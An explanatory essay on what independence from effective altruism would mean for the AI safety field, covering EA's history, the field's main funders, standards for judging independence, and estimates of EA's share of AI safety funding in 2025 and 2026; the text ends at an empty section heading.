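# What independence from effective altruism would mean for the AI safety field

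## Effective altruism and the AI safety field

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how money and time can do the most good. The AI safety field consists of the people and organisations working to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. EA donors funded many of the field's early institutions, and many followers of EA chose AI safety as a career. In 2026 this connection became a political dispute in the United States over whether the field, or a given organisation in it, is independent of the movement. The answer depends on which kind of connection is meant.

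### What effective altruism is

*Frequent questions & honest objections*, a guide on the movement's website, describes effective altruism as both research into which problems matter most and how best to solve them, and a wider movement of people who act on the findings. They might give money, change careers or volunteer, for example. Followers need only accept that helping others matters and that, other things equal, a larger benefit is better than a smaller one. *Effective altruism in depth*, a longer introduction on the same site, adds that followers should pay attention to the size of a benefit, give no extra weight to people merely because they live nearby, stay ready to change their minds, and accept that money given to one cause is not available for another.

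EA has no leader and no membership roll. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit, runs conferences, supports local groups and maintains an online forum, but it does not direct the movement. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped start EA, wrote in *Decision making and decentralisation in EA* that nobody owns the name and anyone can claim it. He still thought power was unevenly spread, and placed EA's decision-making "in the middle" between centralised and decentralised.

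There is no list of who belongs to EA, so anyone checking an organisation's independence can't simply look up whether its director does. They can look up grants, past jobs, board seats and published work. The lack of a list also makes the movement's size uncertain. According to its website, it has tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cite a 2024 survey whose respondents were mostly male (68.8%) and left-leaning (70%), with an average age of 32.

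### How AI became one of its causes

EA draws on an argument that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. Most people agree that they should save a drowning child even if it ruins their clothes. Singer held that distance makes no moral difference, so they should also give up larger comforts to save lives abroad. According to an article by the news agency AFP in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance in 2007 to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do with the money they receive. Two years later, MacAskill and his fellow Oxford philosopher Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give at least 10 percent of their income.

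Global poverty suited this method well because donors could compare results. GiveWell estimates that insecticide-treated bed nets save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, while governments in rich countries typically spend more than $1 million to save a life. Effective altruists applied the same kind of comparison to animals. Nearly 10 billion land animals live and die on American factory farms each year, but advocacy against factory farming receives about $97 million, compared with around $5 billion for pet shelters.

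EA similarly came to focus on catastrophic risks, such as pandemics and AI, by looking for problems that are large, solvable and neglected. *Effective altruism in depth* estimates that only a few thousand researchers work on alignment (the problem of making AI systems further human values), compared with hundreds of thousands, and possibly millions, who work to make the systems more powerful.

AI safety now gets more emphasis within EA than any other cause, but Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, rejects the idea that EA and AI safety are the same thing. In Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), he pointed out that global health and development has received much more money for many years.

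### Longtermism and the rationalist community

Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. Its main premise is that far more people may live in the future than have lived so far, so an event that cut the future short would destroy an enormous amount of good. MacAskill and other EA philosophers developed the view as worries about AI grew, and it became central to the movement.

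Neither effective altruism (EA) nor concern about AI requires longtermism. Someone who gives only to malaria charities is practising EA and may reject longtermism altogether. An AI catastrophe would also harm people alive today, so an organisation can work on AI risk without accepting longtermism, and refuting longtermism does not by itself refute the case for AI safety.

The rationalist community is separate from EA but shares many of its members. It grew up online and in the San Francisco Bay Area around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Rationalists are chiefly interested in how to reason well under uncertainty, whereas EA began with charity. AFP stresses that both groups reason in probabilities and treat preventing human extinction as a top priority. But Yudkowsky was writing about AI before EA took shape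 as a movement, so EA adopted a concern that already existed. People can still come to AI safety through the rationalists without any interest in other EA causes, such as anti-malaria bed nets or farm animal welfare.

### The parts of the AI safety field

People disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from a simple definition of AI safety as all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They argue that this definition is in tension with how researchers and organisations in the field think and talk. The choice of definition affects any judgement about the field's independence from EA. A broad definition includes researchers who study present-day harms such as discrimination, and who generally call their work AI ethics and stand apart from EA. A definition limited to catastrophe leaves a smaller field in which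 EA has a larger part.

Even under the narrower definition, the field includes different kinds of organisations. Among the nonprofits, Redwood Research develops methods for keeping AI systems under control, METR measures what AI systems can do without human help, and Epoch AI publishes data on AI progress. The university groups include the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which does technical research, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown, which studies policy.

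The large AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ their own safety teams. These teams answer to their employers. OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team in July 2023 and promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power over four years, then disbanded it in May 2024.

Governments were the last to enter the field. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart, a centre in the Commerce Department, has changed its name twice and is now called CAISSI. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

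### How EA helped to build the field

Before 2014 the field had a few researchers and almost no money. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, was working on the mathematics of idealised agents. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide audience in 2014. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, held a conference in Puerto Rico that produced an open letter on AI.

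Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with roots in GiveWell, began to fund technical safety research the same year. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a dataset of 323 events in the field's history, puts the grantmaker's spending on that work at $1.19 million in 2015 and $43.2 million in 2017, of which $30 million was a single grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also gave the Berkeley centre $5.6 million over two years and put $55 million over five years into founding the Georgetown centre. The grantmaker, which took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025, now says that it "jumpstarted" the field. That is a fair description of its role in the field's funding but not in its ideas, since the Oxford institute and Yudkowsky's warnings came about a decade earlier.

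EA organisations also supplied people. 80,000 Hours, a careers service that grew out of EA, advises people on how to enter AI safety, and Nolan and Forlini report that many EA adherents went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed AI could do both great good and great harm. A second large EA donor, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, funded many grants in 2022 through his FTX Future Fund, until his exchange collapsed that November.

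The field's funding has changed since then, though how much is debatable. *A genealogy of AI safety* concludes that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. That conclusion is based on the individual grants listed in the dataset, which total about $335 million from all sources for 2024 to mid-2026. But Coefficient Giving's own figures for 2024 and 2025 total $519 million, so the dataset evidently omits much private funding, and the conclusion looks doubtful for recent years.

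### The main funders

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It became a separate organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). For most of its history it worked "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures" (Coefficient Giving, *The Story Behind Our New Name*, 2025). When it changed its name, it opened its programmes to other donors, who were already contributing over $100 million across all causes in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

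Coefficient Giving's spending on AI is rising fast. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and the training of new people, with more than $1 billion likely in 2026.

*AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest on the EA Forum, lists the other funders. Its amounts are best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gives through another.

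| Funder | What it is | Expected AI safety giving, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker that relies mainly on Moskovitz and Tuna | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser that recommends grants to major donors | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit concerned with AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems | $100 million |
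| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Fund for the giving of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $30 million |
| Lightcone Commons | New fund with first money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $20 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric Schmidt, formerly head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt | $20 million |

Several smaller funders each handle roughly $10 million a year or less. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps. Manifund is a platform where every grant is public. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, began making grants in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund, which started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, makes small grants to individuals and new projects.

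According to the bulletin, Coefficient Giving's total for all causes in 2025 was also around $1 billion. If the forecast for 2026 holds, AI safety alone will receive about as much that year as all causes together did in 2025. Coefficient Giving is increasing its grants to global health too, but the gap that Robinson described is probably narrowing.

### Six dimensions of dependence

The label "effective altruism" covers a philosophy, a community and a set of organisations, according to GreaterWrong's *Effective Altruism*, an entry on a rationalist website. A research group may have dealings with one of these and none with the others. It helps to separate six respects, or dimensions, in which the field can depend on EA:

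- Funding concerns who pays. Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research.
- Personnel concerns who works in an organisation and whom they are close to. Karnofsky, the co-founder of GiveWell, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.
- Founding networks are the circles from which an organisation's founders came. The computer scientist Stuart Russell set up the Berkeley centre together with people inspired by EA.
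- Governance concerns who can appoint, dismiss or overrule an organisation's leaders. The issue is not peculiar to EA: critics raised it about CAISSI in 2026, after the centre received a request to report informally to a White House office.
- Ideas are the beliefs that guide the choice of problems. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that EA, longtermism and the study of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) are foundational to the field.
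- Community norms are shared habits of work, such as debating research on web forums and running forecasts and prize competitions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual world of their own outside the universities.

### Why the question is pressing now

In September 2026, Trump administration officials began to attack AI safety as an EA project. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Gold (2026) described in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* an online campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy. Yet many people whose work draws on EA's ideas do not use the label. Neither Daniela Amodei nor her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief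 executive, identifies as an effective altruist, although Time magazine found deep EA ties among the company's early staff and funders. Attacks on EA can therefore affect people who reject the label, and rejecting it does not change who funded the work or who hired whom.

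## Stating what is claimed to be independent, and in what respect

Nobody can check the claim "AI safety is independent of EA" until the speaker has made four choices:

- The unit is the thing that is supposed to be independent. It may be the whole field, an organisation, a person or a research result.
- The dimension is one of the six described earlier, such as funding or governance.
- The standard is the test it has to pass. People use at least four, which concern its origin, its ties, who controls it and whether it could survive alone.
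- The boundary of EA settles which people, donors and ideas belong to the movement.

Two people who agree on every fact about an organisation can still disagree about its independence if they choose differently.

Political philosophers have had the same trouble with the word "freedom". MacCallum (1967) argued in *Negative and Positive Freedom* that freedom always has three parts: a person, an obstacle the person is free from, and something the person is free to do. Speakers often leave a part out. "Free beer", for example, means that people are free from the usual rules of the market to drink beer without paying. MacCallum thought that rival camps mostly shared one concept of freedom but disagreed about who is free, from what, and to do what, so he advised asking each writer to specify all three. The same advice works for independence, since a laboratory may be independent of its donor in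 what it publishes but not in how many people it can hire.

Some legal scholars would go further and drop the word "independence". Kornhauser (2002), in *Is Judicial Independence a Useful Concept?*, argued that it is not, partly because disputes over the definition never go away. He thought scholars could study how particular institutions affect courts' work without mentioning independence. Politicians and journalists are unlikely to give up the word in the argument over EA, but a reader can replace it with a narrower question, such as who could close a given organisation.

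### An invented example

The following field is invented. It has three organisations, and the budgets could be in any currency.

| | Organisation 1 | Organisation 2 | Organisation 3 | Whole field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Money from EA donors | 0 | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| Staff | 100 | 60 | 40 | 200 |
| Staff who identify with EA | 10 | 30 | 32 | 72 |
| Founder | From EA | From outside EA | From EA | Two of three from EA |

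EA supplies 38% of the field's money and 36% of its staff, so one could fairly say that most of the field is not EA. But two of the three organisations get most of their budget from EA, and those two employ half the staff. The average organisation gets 60% of its money from EA, which is higher than the field's 38% because this average gives tiny Organisation 3 the same weight as Organisation 1.

If a government institute with a budget of 100 and no EA money joins the field, EA's share of the field's money falls from 38% to 19%, but Organisations 2 and 3 are exactly as dependent as before. A claim about the field therefore can't substitute for a claim about an organisation in it. Lawyers make a similar distinction between the independence of the judiciary and that of a single judge. Zagel and Winkler, in *The Independence of Judges*, complain that people who write about structural protections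 seldom discuss the individual judge.

The choice of dimension matters just as much. Organisation 1 is the most independent in funding and personnel, but its founder came from EA. Organisation 2's founder came from outside EA, but all its funding comes from EA donors.

A person can also be more or less independent of EA than their employer. A committed effective altruist may work at the government institute, and a researcher with no interest in EA may work at Organisation 3. A research result can be more independent than the people who produced it if others with different backers repeat the work and get the same answer.

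### The standard of origin

The standard of origin counts something as independent only if it did not begin in EA. Only Organisation 2 meets this standard. It is easy to apply because founders are usually on record. Founders may also have a lasting effect, since they choose the first problems and hire the first staff. *Imprinting beyond the founding phase*, a study of how a venture's values developed, found that the original imprint lasted.

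The main objection to testing independence by origin is that an origin can never change. If Organisation 1 replaced its founder, its board and every member of staff, it would still fail the test. The imprinting study also found that the founding imprint changed over time in how it worked and how it showed itself, so even a lasting influence may no longer be the one the founders intended.

Critics sometimes use the field's origin to argue that its claims are false, not just that it lacks independence. That risks the genetic fallacy, which *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) describes as arguing for a conclusion solely from the origin of a claim. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) shows that such arguments work better for a belief than against it. If a reliable process produced a belief, the belief is probably true. But if a haphazard process produced it, the belief may still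 be true, since even a magic eight-ball is right half the time. Someone who rejects warnings about AI as probably false because they came from EA would therefore have to show that EA's reasoning on the subject is wrong more often than right, which is much harder than showing that it is careless.

A belief's origin can still be a good reason to doubt it. *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), by the philosopher Maarten Boudry on the Blog of the APA, contrasts smoking bans with Ouija boards. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and the tobacco industry later used this to argue against similar bans elsewhere. The argument fails because overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful. On a Ouija board, a cup seems to spell out messages from the dead. Once people learn that the participants' own unconscious muscle movements push the cup, they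 have little reason left to believe in the ghosts. *The Genetic Fallacy*, a post on the rationalist website LessWrong, makes the related point that people who can't evaluate a move by the chess computer Deep Blue themselves trust it because they understand the code that produced it.

Klement and Boudry differ in emphasis more than in substance. Discrediting the source of a belief doesn't refute the belief, but it removes a reason for holding it, sometimes the only one. In AI safety, a claim's origin should therefore matter little when the claim rests on a test of an AI model that outsiders can rerun. Origin should matter more for an estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, because such an estimate relies heavily on the judgement of whoever makes it.

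### The standard of ties

By the standard of ties, something is independent only if it has no current personal or financial connection to EA. All three organisations in the example fail, even though nine in ten staff at Organisation 1 do not identify with EA and it receives no money from EA donors.

This standard is practical because an outsider can look for ties in public records without guessing at anyone's motives. An organisation can also change its ties, for example by returning a grant or appointing new directors, but it can't change its origin. People are poor judges of whether a friendship or a salary has affected them, which is a reason not to rely on their assurances.

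But the standard rules out almost everyone, because the field is small and most people with long experience in it have at some point worked with, been paid by or shared a house with someone in EA. A strict reading treats one junior employee with EA ties the same as an EA donor who provides all the funding. It also gives people a reason to stop calling themselves effective altruists while keeping the same friends and opinions, which makes the ties harder to find but no weaker.

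A tie also does not show that anyone's conclusions are wrong. Klement imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study indicated that she would otherwise lose the election. It would be a mistake to infer that the position is wrong because of her motive, or that it would be right if it had cost her campaign money. A tie is best treated as a reason to investigate, particularly whether the person at the other end has any power.

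### The standard of control

Something is independent by the standard of control if nobody has the power to direct it on EA's behalf, whatever its connections to EA. Power counts even if it has never been used, and the philosopher Philip Pettit has done the most to explain why it should.

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) equates freedom with not being dominated, or subject to another's will. He imagines a person facing several open doors, with a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will. The person can go through whichever door they like, but only because the doorkeeper allows it. Pettit calls the doorkeeper's power "standby" control. He says a kindly master has it over a slave, and a boss has it over employees who can legally be fired at will.

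The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds the case of a slave who learns to read his master's moods and so suffers less interference. He is better off, but it seems odd to call him freer. A research group may likewise learn which proposals its funder likes and never receive a refusal. On Pettit's account, the lack of refusals doesn't prove that the group is independent, because it may have avoided proposing anything the funder would have refused. The remedy on this account is to reduce the funder's power to interfere, and a binding contract or a second source of money does much more to reduce it than a sincere promise not to use it.

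It is less clear that a grant gives a funder this kind of power. Pettit holds that an offer someone can refuse adds to their options, so an organisation's first grant takes nothing away from it. But once the organisation has hired staff with the money, the funder can heavily penalise an unwelcome decision by ending the grant, and Pettit counts attaching a penalty to an option as interference. The funder could reply that it is only declining to make another offer. This reply is more convincing if the organisation could easily find the money elsewhere.

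Other philosophers think Pettit's idea covers too much, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) surveys their objections. Marilyn Friedman points out that a strong person could always overpower a weaker one, and suggests that only actual or attempted interference should count as domination. M. Victoria Costa replies that a woman who avoids interference by ingratiating herself would then not be dominated, which seems wrong. Keith Dowding objects that some coalition of people could always stop anyone from doing anything. If that is enough for domination, everyone is dominated all the time and nobody has grounds for complaint.

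The usual answer to Dowding is that a group has control only if its members are already organised to act together, or are about to be. A lecturer's students could drive her out of the room if they all chose to, but none of them expects the others to join in. The diners and staff of an expensive restaurant, by contrast, can count on one another to remove a homeless man. By this reasoning, thirty unconnected donors who each gave 1 to Organisation 2 would not control it, but three donors who took advice from the same person and would stop giving together probably would.

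EA has no leader, so it matters who or what can dominate an organisation. Pettit and Frank Lovett hold that only agents can, meaning individuals or groups able to act together. On their view, someone who says that EA controls an organisation has to name the person or body that could give orders. Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan argue that social norms and structures can also dominate, without anyone coordinating them. The standard of control, which is whether anybody can direct an organisation, fits Pettit and Lovett's narrower view. A shared assumption about which problems matter may still shape what the organisation does, but it is clearer to call this dependence in ideas or community norms.

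Control is hard to observe, even when all the formal rules are available. *What Is Judicial Independence?* describes a study by Herron and Randazzo of high courts in post-communist countries. They found that courts with more formal protection from the executive behaved less independently, contrary to what they expected. Written safeguards for an AI safety group, such as a board that its donors can't appoint, are therefore worth checking but not enough to show that the group is independent. It also matters what happened when the group and its donors disagreed, but outsiders rarely hear about that.

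### The standard of survival

Something is independent by the standard of survival if it could continue its work after EA support was withdrawn. If EA donors left the invented field, Organisation 1 would lose no funding, Organisation 2 would lose all of its funding, and Organisation 3 would keep a fifth, enough for about 8 of its 40 staff at the present cost per head. The field would keep 62% of its money. If the people who identify with EA left instead, the field would keep 64% of its staff, and Organisation 2 would still have 30 people.

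This standard disregards ties that make no practical difference and addresses what most concerns people who rely on an organisation's work. It also bears on control, because an organisation that could manage without a donor has less to fear if the donor threatens to leave. The donor therefore has less power over the organisation, even if it never uses that power.

Survival is hard to assess because nobody can observe what would have happened if the donors had left. The answer depends on how much notice they gave and why they left. If they lost interest, other donors might replace them, but after a scandal the others might leave too. The answer also depends on what counts as survival, since eight people at Organisation 3 might keep one project going and abandon the rest.

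An organisation that receives no EA money can still be under EA control. For example, if its founder remains chair of the board and can dismiss the director, she could direct the organisation on EA's behalf.

### Where EA begins and ends

All of these tests require deciding who counts as part of EA, and the movement has no membership list. The narrowest definition includes only people and organisations that use the label. This matches how people describe themselves, but anyone can avoid being counted by dropping the label. A wider definition also includes donors and organisations that follow EA's principles under other names.

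Some critics group effective altruism with a much wider set of movements. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) discusses the acronym TESCREAL, which joins effective altruism and longtermism to rationalism, transhumanism and three other outlooks. Critics use the term to argue that concern about AI catastrophe comes from one bundle of related ideologies, while their opponents answer that the bundle mixes distinct ideas. Overlapping membership is evidence of contact between these groups, but it doesn't make a rationalist donor an EA donor.

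Where the boundary of EA is drawn can reverse a conclusion about independence. Suppose that 20 of the 30 received by Organisation 2 came from a rationalist who has never identified with EA. Reclassifying his money as non-EA funding, with no change in the organisations themselves, lowers EA's share of the field's funding from 38% to 18% and leaves Organisation 3 as the only one that depends on EA for most of its budget.

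Even the field's origin depends on where one draws such lines. Bristow and his co-authors trace alignment research to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory (the study of how to regulate machines and other systems), long before EA. They add that the people now doing this work largely belong to one community, which wants to reduce threats to humanity's survival. Dating the field from its central problem therefore places its origin outside EA, while dating it from the building of its present institutions gives EA a much larger part. Either choice is defensible if the speaker makes it before looking at the numbers and keeps to it.

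### Degrees of independence, and independence from others

Most of these facts are matters of degree. An organisation that gets 51% of its money from EA is hardly different from one that gets 49%, although only the first depends on EA "for most of its budget". Giving the share is more informative than declaring the organisation independent or not.

Control also comes in degrees. Pettit lists several ways in which one agent's power over another can vary, and they apply to funders too. A funder's power may last for years or only until another donor appears. The funder may be able to end a project outright or only make it more expensive. It may be able to interfere without consequences, or it may risk a lawsuit or a public quarrel. A funder that can cancel a grant at any time without giving reasons has much more control than one that has paid for five years in advance, even if both have always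 left the organisation alone.

An organisation can be independent of EA and still depend on someone else. The journalist Greenhouse (2008), in *Independence: why & from what?*, calls judicial independence "easier to salute reflexively than to grasp fully". Suppose that all of Organisation 1's 60 came from one AI company whose products it tests. It would have no EA money, but its conflict of interest would be more obvious than either of the others'. The government institute has no EA money either, but a minister may be able to cut its budget or replace its head.

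Whether this matters depends on why someone wants independence. *Methods of judicial selection & their impact on judicial independence* notes that lawyers value judicial independence as a means to other ends, such as upholding the rule of law. Someone who objects specifically to EA's beliefs may be content if Organisation 2 replaces its EA donors with the company, but someone who wants impartial safety research also has to ask whether Organisation 2 is independent of the company.

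## Measuring dependence on money

Funding is the easiest of the six dimensions to measure, because many grantmakers publish their grants and governments publish their budgets. But the same 2025 figures can put EA's share of the AI safety field's funding at 62%, 76% or 98%, depending on which funders count as EA and which total their funding is compared with.

### Choosing which funders count

Coefficient Giving and the Long-Term Future Fund belong on almost any list of EA funders because of their origins. Whether to include most of the others is open to dispute.

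The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is best split by donor when measuring dependence on EA money. Jaan Tallinn sets his own priorities for the fund, such as speed limits and off-switches for AI, which is a reason to leave his money out, although a little of the fund's money went to building the EA community in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Dustin Moskovitz joined as a second donor in 2026, and his money should count as EA money here if it counts when Coefficient distributes it. The November 2026 edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin* puts his part of SFF's main round at $29 million out of $63 million.

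The Future of Life Institute granted $7.1 million in 2025. It works on the same catastrophic risks as EA funders but has little need for their money, because it received cryptocurrency worth $665 million in 2021.

Donors who own shares in AI companies, such as the OpenAI Foundation, are harder to classify. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, by the founders of a new grants database, expects billions of dollars to flow into AI safety, partly from employees of AI companies. If an Anthropic employee who identifies with EA gives away her shares, her gift is both EA money and company money. It is better to record a donor's beliefs and the source of their wealth separately than to force the gift into one category. The problem hardly arises for 2025, because the bulletin records the OpenAI Foundation as giving nothing to AI safety that year.

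The calculation uses three lists of EA funders:

- The narrow list has only Coefficient, the Long-Term Future Fund and any money Moskovitz gives through other funds.
- The middle list adds Longview Philanthropy and Macroscopic Ventures, whose causes resemble EA's. Longview works on AI and nuclear weapons, for example, and Macroscopic on AI and animal welfare.
- The broad list adds SFF, the Future of Life Institute and several smaller funds that a strict critic would include because they work with EA funders or on the same risks.

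Schmidt Sciences, the OpenAI Foundation and governments are on none of the lists.

### Choosing the total

Philanthropic funding alone is a suitable measure for questions about nonprofits and university groups, which get most of their money from grants. For questions about the whole field, the total also needs to include government institutes. Britain's science department, DSIT (2025), allocated £66 million to the AI Security Institute for the financial year 2025/26, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. The institute also mentions more than £15 million in grants, but these may come out of the £66 million, so adding them could double-count them. Adding the American centre's $10 million brings the government total to about $96 million.

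Company safety teams are the largest gap in the data, because the companies don't publish what they spend on them. A rough method is to multiply the number of safety staff by twice their salary, to allow for offices, computing and other costs. For 2023 this gave a combined total of about $32 million (range $19 million to $54 million) for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller company Conjecture. That figure is too old to use for 2025, and the method probably understates how much computing power the teams use. Which staff to count is also debatable, since making a chatbot refuse dangerous requests is both safety work and product development.

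### Fixing the year and counting money once

Grantmakers usually report commitments, which are promises to pay, often over several years. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* records a September 2025 grant from Coefficient to FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, of $28.7 million over three years. The 2025 figures include the whole sum, although FAR.AI would spend only about $9.6 million a year if it spread the money evenly. Government budgets cover a single year, so a total that combines the two overstates yearly philanthropic spending.

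Timing can also distort the figures. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025, so a comparison that ended in July 2026 would miss it.

Some money also passes through several funders. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through the platform Manifund, so adding the two funders' totals counts that sum twice unless it is subtracted from one of them. Public programmes can also contain EA money. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research in 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. It is safest to attribute each dollar to the donor who first gave it.

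### Low, middle and high shares

Most of the figures in the table come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, with three corrections. SFF's total for 2025 covers all causes, so the table uses the $29 million that *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigns to AI. Manifund's amounts in the table exclude what AISTOF gave through it. The table also omits the $11 million of grants that BlueDot Impact expects to make in 2026, because much of its money comes from Coefficient.

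| Source | 2025, $ million | 2026 forecast, $ million | Lists that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | All |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | 1 | 4 | All |
| Moskovitz through SFF and Lightcone Commons | 0 | 34 | All |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Middle, broad |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | Middle, broad |
| SFF, other money | 29 | 35 | Broad |
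| Lightcone Commons, other money | 0 | 40 | Broad |
| AISTOF | 15 | 40 | Broad |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 | Broad |
| Future of Life Institute | 7 | No figure | Broad |
| Manifund | 4 | 5 | Broad |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | None |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | 10 | None |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | None |
| **All philanthropy** | **565** | **1,838** | |
| British and American government institutes | 96 | 96 | None |
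| **Philanthropy and government** | **661** | **1,934** | |

The low share is the narrow list's total divided by philanthropic and government funding combined. The middle share is the middle list's total divided by the same amount, and the high share is the broad list's total divided by philanthropic funding alone.

| | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 410 ÷ 661 = 62% | 1,038 ÷ 1,934 = 54% |
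| Middle | 500 ÷ 661 = 76% | 1,338 ÷ 1,934 = 69% |
| High | 555 ÷ 565 = 98% | 1,558 ÷ 1,838 = 85% |

The measured share depends more on which list of funders is used than on which total. In 2025, funders on the narrow list supplied 73% of philanthropic money. Adding the government institutes to the total lowers this share to 62%, while using the broad list raises it to 98%.

Including company safety teams would lower every share by an unknown amount. The low share for 2025 would fall to half if companies spent about $159 million on safety that year, and to 35% if they spent $500 million. Anyone who says that EA pays for most of the field therefore has to exclude company teams or guess their budgets.

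The high share is partly circular, because the bulletin was drawn up within the community whose share it is used to measure. It lists funders that people seeking grants for AI safety might approach, and it first circulated on forums where effective altruists and rationalists meet. It omits foundations that pay for work on discrimination or privacy.

### Missing and estimated figures

Coefficient's entry affects the result most, and it has at least three possible values for 2025. Its public database shows $324 million for its main AI fund and $85 million for a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and the bulletin adds the two. Coefficient's own figure for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding is $351 million. Using that figure instead lowers the low share from 62% to 58% and the middle share from 76% to 73%. Past figures in the database also change. The entry for the catastrophic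 risks fund fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks.

Counting spending instead of commitments would make a larger difference. If each Coefficient grant lasted two years and recipients spent it evenly, they would have spent about $260 million in 2025, which is half of the $168 million committed in 2024 plus half of the $351 million committed in 2025. If nothing else in the table changed, the low share would be 51%. Other funders also make grants that last several years, so the true correction is probably smaller.

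Coefficient's rough estimate of total AI safety philanthropy is hard to reconcile with these figures. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), climate philanthropy of $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023 was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, of which Coefficient's $168 million would be 22% to 37%. Yet the same article calls Coefficient and Good Ventures "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy. Coefficient may have used a wider definition of AI safety for the total, or the $168 million may leave out policy grants.

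Only rough estimates exist for several smaller funders. *Announcing Trace*, which introduces Manifund's database of grants, says the database includes such estimates, marked as such, because guesses are more helpful than nothing. *Trace* estimates that AISTOF has given $47 million in all, but individual grants account for only 9% of that. The database also relies mostly on AI to label each grant's cause, and warns that the labels may be wrong. The total for the field leaves out government institutes outside Britain and the United States, as well as most university grants and private gifts.

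### How the figures have changed

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, spent about $46 million on AI safety, roughly one and a half times the $30 million or so that SFF, the second largest, spent. In 2025 Coefficient gave almost seven times as much as Longview, then the second largest. Part of this increase comes from different methods, since the 2023 figure counts only grants labelled as AI safety and the 2025 figure counts two whole funds. But the increase is too large for the methods to explain all of it.

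In July 2026, the *AI safety funder bulletin* noted that the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and that public interest in AI had not yet brought in much money from new donors. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, has since committed €50 million over three to seven years through the GTR AI Safety Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 and was replaced by the Transformative AI Fund.

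All three shares fall between 2025 and 2026, although the money from the narrow list more than doubles. The fall is largely due to the OpenAI Foundation. Without its $250 million, the shares for 2026 would be 62%, 79% and 98%, almost the same as the year before. The $250 million is an estimate based on the foundation's plans, and by November 2026 the foundation had not published a list of the grants. Forecasts also change quickly. Between July and November, the bulletin's figure for Longview fell from about $350 million to $200 million, while its figure for SFF roughly doubled. It is too early to conclude that the field is becoming less dependent on EA money.

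The British and American institutes together received about a sixth as much as the philanthropic total in 2025, which is further reason to doubt that government funding has overtaken philanthropy.

### Restricted and unrestricted grants

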